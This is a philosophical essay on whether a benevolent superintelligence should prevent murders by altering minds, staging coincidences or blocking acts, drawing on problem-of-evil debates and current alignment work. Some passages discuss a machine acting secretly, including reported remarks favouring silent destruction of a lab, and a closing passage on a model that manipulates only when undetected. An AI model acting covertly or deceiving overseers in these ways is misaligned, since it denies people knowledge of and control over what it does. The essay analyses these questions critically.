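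For the same reason, people's later approval can't show that a change was right if the change itself produced the approval. Suppose Nora's friends think there is a 70% chance that some treatment would improve her. If the treatment leaves her judgement intact, she might approve of it afterwards in 90% of cases where it is good and 30% where it is bad. Her approval would then raise the chance that it was good to

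(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 88%.

If the treatment makes her 99% likely to approve of it whether or not it improved her, the chance that it did stays at 70%, however warmly she recommends it. The children in Harris's example do not know what they are missing, so they might grow up grateful to the machine that blinded them, and their gratitude would be no better evidence than her approval.

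Other people who haven't changed can still supply evidence. Nora's sister might notice that the children have become lonely and think the improvement wasn't worth it. But if the machine changes the sister too, and later generations grow up with the new values, there may be nobody left who sees children's loneliness as a reason to change back.

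## Why a benevolent machine might leave people as they are

If a benevolent machine left people unaltered, they could tell it when it had made a mistake. But some of them would commit murders that it could have prevented. Religious believers have long faced a similar problem, because they hold that a good and all-powerful God foresees every atrocity and allows it. Luck compared a superintelligence with God to defend the superintelligence's power over people. The wider debate about God and evil is more relevant to how a machine should use that power, because philosophers have proposed several ways of preventing atrocities and argued about the drawbacks of each.

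### Mackie's challenge

In 1955 the philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that believers contradict themselves when they say that God is omnipotent and wholly good and that evil exists. Sterba (2024) explains in *God and Purported Logical Arguments from Evil and Suffering* that Mackie needed two further premises: a good being always eliminates evil as far as it can, and nothing limits what an omnipotent being can do.

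Believers often answer that God allows evil because he gave people free will. Mackie disagreed, arguing that an omnipotent God could have made a world where everybody is free and always chooses well, since such a world involves no contradiction.

Alvin Plantinga replied with the free will defence, which assumes that nothing determines a free choice in advance. If God caused people to choose well, they would not be choosing freely, so free people must decide for themselves whether to do wrong. Even an omnipotent God may therefore have been unable to create a world with moral good and no moral evil. By 1982 Mackie had conceded that evil does not prove the central doctrines of theism inconsistent, though he denied that this solved the problem.

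Plantinga only needs to show that his story is possible. In *Evil for freedom's sake?*, David Lewis (1993) finds this standard too easy, and jokes that even the hypothesis that pigs fly would meet it if it somehow explained evil. People deciding what a machine should do need a plausible story. They have to believe that undetermined choices are valuable enough to justify allowing murder.

Mackie's challenge can be applied to a machine. Why shouldn't it give everyone a character that leads to good choices every time? Compatibilists can't use Plantinga's defence to answer this. Lewis, himself a compatibilist, points out that on their view God could prevent all evildoing by shaping people's characters and still leave them free.

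But a creator who decides what sort of people to make overrides nobody's wishes, whereas the machine would arrive when billions of people already had characters and views on whether to keep them. Lewis also reports John Bishop's worry that a God who constantly steered people back to the right path would spoil any loving relationship with them. The worry is easy to understand if one imagines a husband treating his wife this way.

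Even if Plantinga's assumption is true, the free will defence is an objection to the God Machine but hardly to moral enhancement. The defence implies that nobody can guarantee that free people will choose well, but it doesn't rule out making bad choices less likely. If a treatment lowered a man's chance of committing murder from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 and left each decision undetermined, he would still be free in Plantinga's sense.

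Unlike God, a machine may also have to allow an evil for the sake of its good effects, because it has to work through causes. Lewis notes that an omnipotent being never has to do this, since it could produce those effects directly. If a young man will learn to be careful with other people's feelings only by losing a friend, the machine may have to let him lose one.

### Free only when it is safe

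Lewis describes a strategy that seems to get around Plantinga's defence. If God knew how each person would use their freedom on every occasion, he could leave people free whenever they would choose well and withhold their freedom whenever they wouldn't. Nobody would do evil, and many choices would still be free. Savulescu and Persson's God Machine follows nearly the same policy for grave crimes.

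One objection is that this freedom is bogus. If a woman had been about to choose evil, God would have foreseen it and taken away her freedom, so it seems she never had that option. Lewis thinks the answer depends on how the predictor knows. A time traveller who has already seen her choice would have seen something else if she had chosen differently, so a policy based on his reports would leave her no real option. An expert psychologist predicts from her past and regularities in human behaviour. If she had surprised him, he would have been wrong, and she would have acted freely.

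A superintelligence would presumably predict as the psychologist does. But Lewis's reply also requires a commitment to leave her free whatever happens. A machine could meet this condition by predicting on Monday that she will harm nobody that week and then not interfering until the next Monday. The God Machine makes no such commitment. It watches until the moment of decision and would intervene if its prediction proved wrong. By Lewis's reasoning, people under it have only the bogus kind of freedom, although they may still be responsible for what they do if Frankfurt is right. A machine that did commit itself would leave people genuinely free, but somebody would die whenever it failed to predict a killing.

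### Stopping the blow and leaving the decision

Steven Boër proposed that God could let people choose freely and use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the harm they intended. Dilley (1982), in *Is the Free Will Defence Irrelevant?*, calls this the "Boër reform". Boër thinks that free will requires only the ability to choose and to try, not to succeed. If he is right, free will may explain why people make wicked choices, but not why anybody gets hurt.

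A machine could adopt this policy without access to people's brains. As the man outside the bar swings at his victim, a taxi could pull up between them, or a door could open in his face. He would keep his free will and lose only the freedom to carry out this decision. The machine therefore has a third option besides changing people's minds and letting their victims die.

| What the machine does | What the man believes | What happens if the machine has misjudged him |
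|---|---|---|
| Alters his decision | That he thought better of it | He drops a harmless plan and nobody finds out |
| Stages a coincidence | That he was unlucky | It looks like bad luck |
| Blocks the attack openly | That the machine stopped him | He complains, and people can investigate |
| Calls the police | That somebody reported him | The police find nothing wrong and let him go |
| Does nothing | That he has killed a man | Nobody loses anything |

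Openly blocking an attack has two large advantages over altering the attacker's decision. The attacker learns what he was willing to do, so he can be ashamed of it and a court can try him for the attempt. People can also notice the God Machine's mistakes. If it mistook an operation for an attack and disabled the scalpel, the surgeon would complain at once, but would see nothing to complain about if it had changed the surgeon's mind instead.

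Staged coincidences lose both advantages, and they would not stay secret for long. Suppose that a gun normally misfires once in 200 shots, and that a sceptic puts the odds of a hidden protector at one in a million. If the protector makes every murderer's gun misfire, each misfire is 200 times as likely with a protector as without one. After three attempted murders in a row have failed in this way, the odds in favour of a protector are

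200 × 200 × 200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8 to 1.

*In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (Coughlan, 1987) argues that the case for calling free will irrelevant faces a dilemma. It is easy to construct one, at least, for a machine that blocks every murder. If people don't know about the blocking, the machine has to deceive them on an enormous scale and will probably fail. If they do know, few will seriously try to kill anyone, since people don't set out to do what they know is impossible. The freedom to decide on murder would then be almost as empty as it is under the God Machine.

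There is still a difference between the two. A man who gives up a murder because he knows it would fail is responding to a fact about the world. The machine has given him a reason not to try, as a locked safe gives a burglar one, but he is still free to hate his uncle.

### Stalin in a playpen

Lewis considers a version of Boër's idea in which God puts every free creature in a playpen. Stalin could have ordered as many executions as he wanted without anybody dying, and he need not have known about the playpen. Lewis suggests God might have decided against this because Stalin's choices would have lost most of their significance if nobody's life depended on them. On this view, the significance of a choice depends on what happens to other people as well as on how good or evil the act is in itself.

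Lewis imagines a prisoner in the Gulag who prays for rescue. God refuses, because a rescue would take the prisoner's fate out of Stalin's hands and so make Stalin's freedom less significant. Lewis admits that he is "of two minds" about whether this is monstrous.

Lewis then asks why human rescuers shouldn't reason in the same way. They have other things to consider, but he thinks these don't fully explain the difference. For people, the significance of a murderer's freedom seems to count for nothing at all against the victim's life, and he doesn't know why.

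If a wrongdoer's freedom counts for nothing when a police officer decides what to do, it is hard to see why it should count for a machine that people built partly to protect them. Bishop suggested to Lewis that protection by an almighty God would be too complete to leave wrongdoers significant freedom, whereas people's fallible efforts do leave it. A superintelligence might be reliable enough to resemble God in this way. But if it therefore stopped 99% of homicides and deliberately allowed the rest, about 4,150 people would die each year, at the 2024 rate, to keep murderers' choices significant. The machine could give their families no better explanation than the prisoner got.

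Life without murder would not have to be trivial either. Lewis himself describes an important choice in which neither option is evil. In his example, dirt has gradually covered a splendid painting, and the dirty painting is splendid in its own way. Either choice, to clean it or to leave it, would destroy something valuable. People protected from murder would still face choices like this, and they could still betray their friends.

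### What a just state would do

Sterba argues that a good God would behave like a just state, which restricts an attacker's freedom because the victim's freedom from assault matters more. Plantinga assumes that God promotes freedom by leaving people alone. Sterba replies that God could have promoted far more of the freedom that matters by sometimes interfering.

He bases his argument on moral requirements that he thinks everyone should accept. One is to prevent horrendous consequences when doing so is easy, violates nobody's rights and sacrifices no other good. Another is never to use objectionable means to secure a good that unobjectionable means would secure just as easily. A machine that followed this rule would not rewrite a man's mind to prevent a murder if it could prevent the murder just as easily by locking a door.

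Sterba, in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?*, also limits when God should act. He accepts that the value of freedom might justify leaving people alone while they imagine a crime, intend it and take the first steps, but he thinks God should intervene at the final stage, for example just before a torturer begins. This rule would work well for a machine because many people imagine killing someone but hardly any attempt it, so waiting would prevent most false alarms.

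Waiting until someone is about to do something horrendous, and then stopping them, would not work for every danger. Releasing a virus may take only a second, although the machine could confiscate the flask beforehand. Climate change has no such moment, because billions of people each add a little to it. Blocking harmful acts therefore does little to answer Persson and Savulescu's argument that people need better motives to stop overusing shared resources.

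The philosopher William Hasker objects that Sterba's God would turn the world into a "moral kindergarten". If God always stepped in, good people might see no reason to protect anyone. Sterba replies that God could adjust his help to what people do. If they tried to stop a horrendous crime and were about to fail, God would ensure that they succeeded. If they chose not to try, he would prevent only the horrendous part and leave the victim with a lesser but still serious harm, for which the bystanders would bear most of the responsibility.

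Outside the bar, this means that the machine makes sure the victim goes home unhurt if a passer-by grabs the attacker's arm, but lets him suffer a broken jaw if everyone just watches. This gives people a reason to help, but only by allowing an injury the machine could have prevented. That is hard to reconcile with the principle behind Sterba's requirements, which is never to do evil that good may come. The machine could teach the bystanders much the same lesson by telling them afterwards that the man would have died if it had relied on them to save him.

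*Major Gaps in Sterba's New Atheological Argument from Evil* (2022) objects that people would notice such a policy, and that knowing God was monitoring their every move would leave them much less able to make morally significant choices. This is a good objection to a God who prevents all serious harm, but it is weaker against the present version of Sterba's argument, which he narrowed in response to Hasker to cover only especially horrendous consequences. Under that narrower policy, a woman tempted to cheat her sister out of an inheritance would know that God would not stop her.

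The same paper describes ways God might be justified in not intervening. People might have agreed before they were born to live in a dangerous world, or victims might approve in an afterlife, once they understood what good had come of their suffering. A machine can't rely on either possibility, because nobody consented before birth and it can do nothing for the dead.

The machine also couldn't excuse itself by pointing to the overall balance of good and evil. Coughlan holds that a free will theodicy, an account of why God permits evil for the sake of freedom, requires only that good outweigh evil overall. That might justify creating a world, but it doesn't justify ignoring someone in it, just as a lifeguard who lets a child drown isn't excused because the other swimmers enjoyed themselves.

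### Ivan Karamazov and the God Machine

Harris calls the God Machine "a million times worse than Milton's God", who leaves people free to fall. Persson and Savulescu answer with Ivan Karamazov's story of a little girl whose parents abuse her, and suggest that reading it might have made Harris less confident. God could stop the parents but doesn't, whereas the machine would. Persson and Savulescu count this in the machine's favour because they consider any value in the parents' freedom "vanishingly small" beside the harm to the child. They are puzzled that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of God but would be horrified by the God Machine.

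Ivan's story is as good an argument for intervening as any, but it doesn't favour the God Machine over other ways of intervening. The girl needs somebody to take her away from her parents, and a machine that knew what was happening could arrange that with a phone call. Ivan's complaint about her suffering would not apply to a machine that rescued her and left her parents' minds alone.

Persson and Savulescu might reply that a phone call is less certain to work, because the police may arrive late and the parents may have another child. That gives the machine a reason to use more reliable methods when milder ones fail, but not to begin by altering minds or to read everyone else's.

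### Help that leaves people something to do

A benevolent machine could do much more for people than protect them from atrocities, and Yudkowsky worried in a 2009 essay, *Free to Optimize*, that it might do too much. He begins with the legal principle that courts should follow earlier decisions. He had thought this showed misplaced respect for the past until he learned the usual rationale, that predictable law lets people plan. The law gives people a stable setting in which they can improve their own lives, and doesn't have to make the world perfect itself.

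Yudkowsky sees two dangers in people being helped by something far more intelligent than they are. It may help so much that their choices no longer affect how things turn out. Or they may trust it so completely that they stop trying, as some children do when their parents give them a $100 million trust fund.

The machine could keep people trying by pretending that it wouldn't help them. Yudkowsky objects that people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. The machine might instead alter people so that they kept trying no matter how much help they expected. Yudkowsky does not rule this out, but he usually looks for ways to change people's environments before he considers changing people, and he would make any such changes slowly.

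He gives the example of a machine that wants someone to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it hands him $250. This looks like a tiny contribution, only 0.025% of the total. But suppose the machine would have made up any shortfall, however large. If the man earns *e* dollars, he ends up with

max(*e*, 1,000,000),

so nothing he earns below a million makes any difference. If the machine gave him a million at the start and then left, he would end up with

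1,000,000 + *e*,

and every dollar he earned would make him a dollar richer. The larger gift costs 4,000 times as much, but it leaves more of his future up to him.

A guarantee of safety might have a similar effect. If the machine made sure that no child ever died on the road, a father's patience in teaching his daughter to cross would no longer help keep her alive. Most fathers would accept the guarantee anyway. Yudkowsky himself says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the machine cured it. Protection from murder seems more like a cure for cancer than a career, and murder victims can't steer their lives at all. His argument therefore counts against a machine that manages people's work, marriages and characters, but not against one that stops killers.

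He suggests that the machine could instead improve the rules by which the world works and otherwise leave people alone. The rules would be stable, and simple enough for people to understand and use. He points out that people learn how gravity works and design aeroplanes accordingly, rather than praying for gravity to ignore their aeroplanes. He imagines a more pleasant world that is "free of meddling gods".

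A rule of this kind could be that guns cannot fire at a human being. The machine would not have to read minds, predict who was dangerous or stage coincidences to enforce it. Everybody would know about the rule, and it would apply equally to the people in charge of the machine. But it would prevent a police officer from shooting a man who was about to kill a hostage. Someone could add an exception for the police, and then withhold it from officers who meant to commit murder, but each addition would make the rule harder to understand and easier to abuse.

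A reader of the essay made this objection more generally, arguing that the improvements people want may be so complicated that applying them takes intelligence, and people would then be living under an alien mind after all. The reply was that people can predict a judge, whose reasoning is also complicated, because their own minds work in a similar way. According to the same reply, though, a world containing something smarter than humans is less predictable even in this respect. This favours a few crude rules over many clever ones, even though crude rules will sometimes fail.

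### Would anyone want an AI god?

Yudkowsky has since sounded more willing to accept a superintelligence that intervenes in human affairs. In the Vox article *The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI’s biggest problem* (December 2025), a journalist asked him and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio whether a superintelligence would be desirable even if it were perfectly aligned with human values. She told them a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages on a point of law. He calls on heaven to prove him right, and a divine voice does. Rabbi Yoshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's decision stands.

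Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI will kill everyone, believes that aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle, although nobody yet knows how. He thinks people should build one once they can do it safely, and he would want it to follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. When a journalist asked whether it should make decisions such as dropping a bomb, he said he was "broadly okay with it", provided 80% of humanity would be 80% coherent about what they would want if they knew everything the machine knew.

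He also suggested that if most people would want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, the machine should destroy it, perhaps without telling anyone. He said the ethical thing might be for it to act as "the silent divine intervention", which would mean people didn't have to choose whether to obey a machine that knew better than they did.

According to the Vox article, Yudkowsky worried a little about human agency, and his "maybe" shows some hesitation. Still, silent intervention is hard to reconcile with his 2009 essay, in which he wanted rules that people could understand and defended their wish not to be fooled about who was steering their lives. His 80% threshold could also leave 1.6 billion people on the losing side. Even so, the machine in his example destroys a building and leaves the scientists' convictions unchanged. This is similar to Boër's reform, though violent, and does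 not involve moral enhancement.

Bengio sided with Rabbi Yoshua, saying that even a god-like intelligence "should not be the one deciding for us what we want". In his view, human values come from emotion, empathy and compassion as well as reason, so they are not an external truth that a machine could discover on people's behalf. When the journalist asked about building in coherent extrapolated volition, he replied that he was not willing to give up "that sovereignty".

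The two men disagree about whether a machine should act on what it calculates people would want, but they may disagree less about preventing murder. Bengio's objection would apply to a machine that decides how much Nora ought to love her children, but not obviously to one that protects the victim outside the bar, who has already decided for himself that he wants to live.

The philosopher Ruth Chang, whom the journalist also interviewed, has written about "hard choices", in which no option is best. A woman may want to become both a nun and a mother, and no amount of intelligence will reveal which is better, because there is no common scale on which to compare them. Chang wants AI to recognise such choices and hand them back to people. Whether to beat a stranger to death is not a hard choice in this sense, so a machine could prevent the beating and still leave the woman to decide for herself.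 But Chang thinks it would be a terrible idea to let AI make most important decisions, because people would gradually lose their sensitivity to what matters.

The article ends with an idea from the philosopher of religion John Hick, who held that God keeps some distance from human affairs so that people can develop agency and moral character. An AI might do the same, although it would be harder for a machine to seem distant, because everyone would know it existed and could ask it for help.

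Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* warns that treating AI as a replacement for God is idolatry. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for AI developers, told the *New York Times* that AI "displaces God". In the Hastings Center essay *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Gregory Kaebnick responds with a question from Plato: are good things good because God chooses them, or does God choose them because they are good? A believer can say that God and goodness are inseparable, but Kaebnick argues that nobody can say this about AI, because it is easy to imagine an AI choosing something bad.

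He concludes that blind acceptance is dangerous and that people must keep judging what AI does, however powerful it becomes. This gives a benevolent machine another reason not to alter people's values, since doing so would also alter the standard by which people judge it.

### What developers ask of AI now

AI companies already have to decide how far their systems should try to improve the people who use them. *Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, surveys the methods developers use to shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI sets out guidelines in a model specification. Anthropic trains its models to have traits such as curiosity and honesty. Developers can also have a model criticise its own answers against a written set of principles, often called a constitution.

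So far, most of this work has concerned what a system must not do. *Positive Alignment* lists subliminal influence, deceptive persuasion and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities among the harms that developers try to prevent. The God Machine would exert something very like subliminal influence every time it acted, and so would Crutchfield's hidden programme of moral enhancement.

Present systems restrain wrongdoers mainly by refusing to help them. The earliest language models rejected almost no harmful requests, and current ones reject more than 97%. Refusal leaves the user's mind alone, but it can't stop somebody who already has a weapon. It also leaks. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, independently of the others, a person who tried ten times would get through with a probability of

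1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26%.

*Positive Alignment* argues that developers should build AI that actively helps people to flourish, but warns that this could become paternalism. A system might contain hidden assumptions about the good life, push its users towards a narrow set of values and present this as benevolence. To avoid this, the paper proposes that users and communities decide what the system aims at. It contrasts "consented guidance", in which people authorise a system to help them live up to their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals.

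Nora, for example, believes that all children matter equally but doesn't live that way. She could ask an assistant to remind her of this belief whenever she was about to book an expensive holiday. That would be consented guidance. If the company that made the assistant decided she ought to be more generous and designed it to influence her, that would be imposition, even if she gave away the same amount. A norm that allows only consented guidance would let a superintelligence offer moral enhancement only to people who asked for it.

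This norm works best when the person receiving guidance is also the person whose life is at stake. Neither the man outside the bar nor his victim has asked the machine for help. A ban on manipulation would stop the machine from tampering with the attacker's brain, but it doesn't settle whether the machine should block his fist, call the police or do nothing. Developers can mostly ignore this question while their systems only answer requests, but they could not if a system could foresee and prevent the attack.

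Letting communities choose raises a further problem, because their members may disagree. A strict religious community might want a system that encouraged obedience, but a teenage girl who grew up there might not. If the community consented anyway, it would be imposing the system on her.

It is also unclear what it would mean for a superintelligence not to steer people. Suppose a woman asks whether she should phone her estranged brother, and of two honest and helpful answers, one would give the pair a 30% chance of making up and the other 60%. A present-day assistant isn't choosing between these odds because it doesn't know them, but a superintelligence might know them, and would then be choosing between them whichever answer it gave.

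Yudkowsky offers a possible solution in *Free to Optimize*, where he suggests that a person might not mind the gift of $250 if the machine had decided on it without predicting the final outcome in such detail. Similarly, a superintelligence could answer the woman's question by a fixed rule, such as giving the most relevant considerations, without working out what she would do next. This would leave the decision more fully to her, but the superintelligence would have to ignore knowledge that might have reunited her with her brother.

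Finally, writing a norm down does not ensure that a machine will follow it. *Positive Alignment* notes that a model may learn an objective that merely matched the intended one during training. A model trained not to manipulate people might learn only to avoid manipulation that people could detect. It would pass every test its developers could give it, but it could manipulate people once it was clever enough to do so unnoticed.
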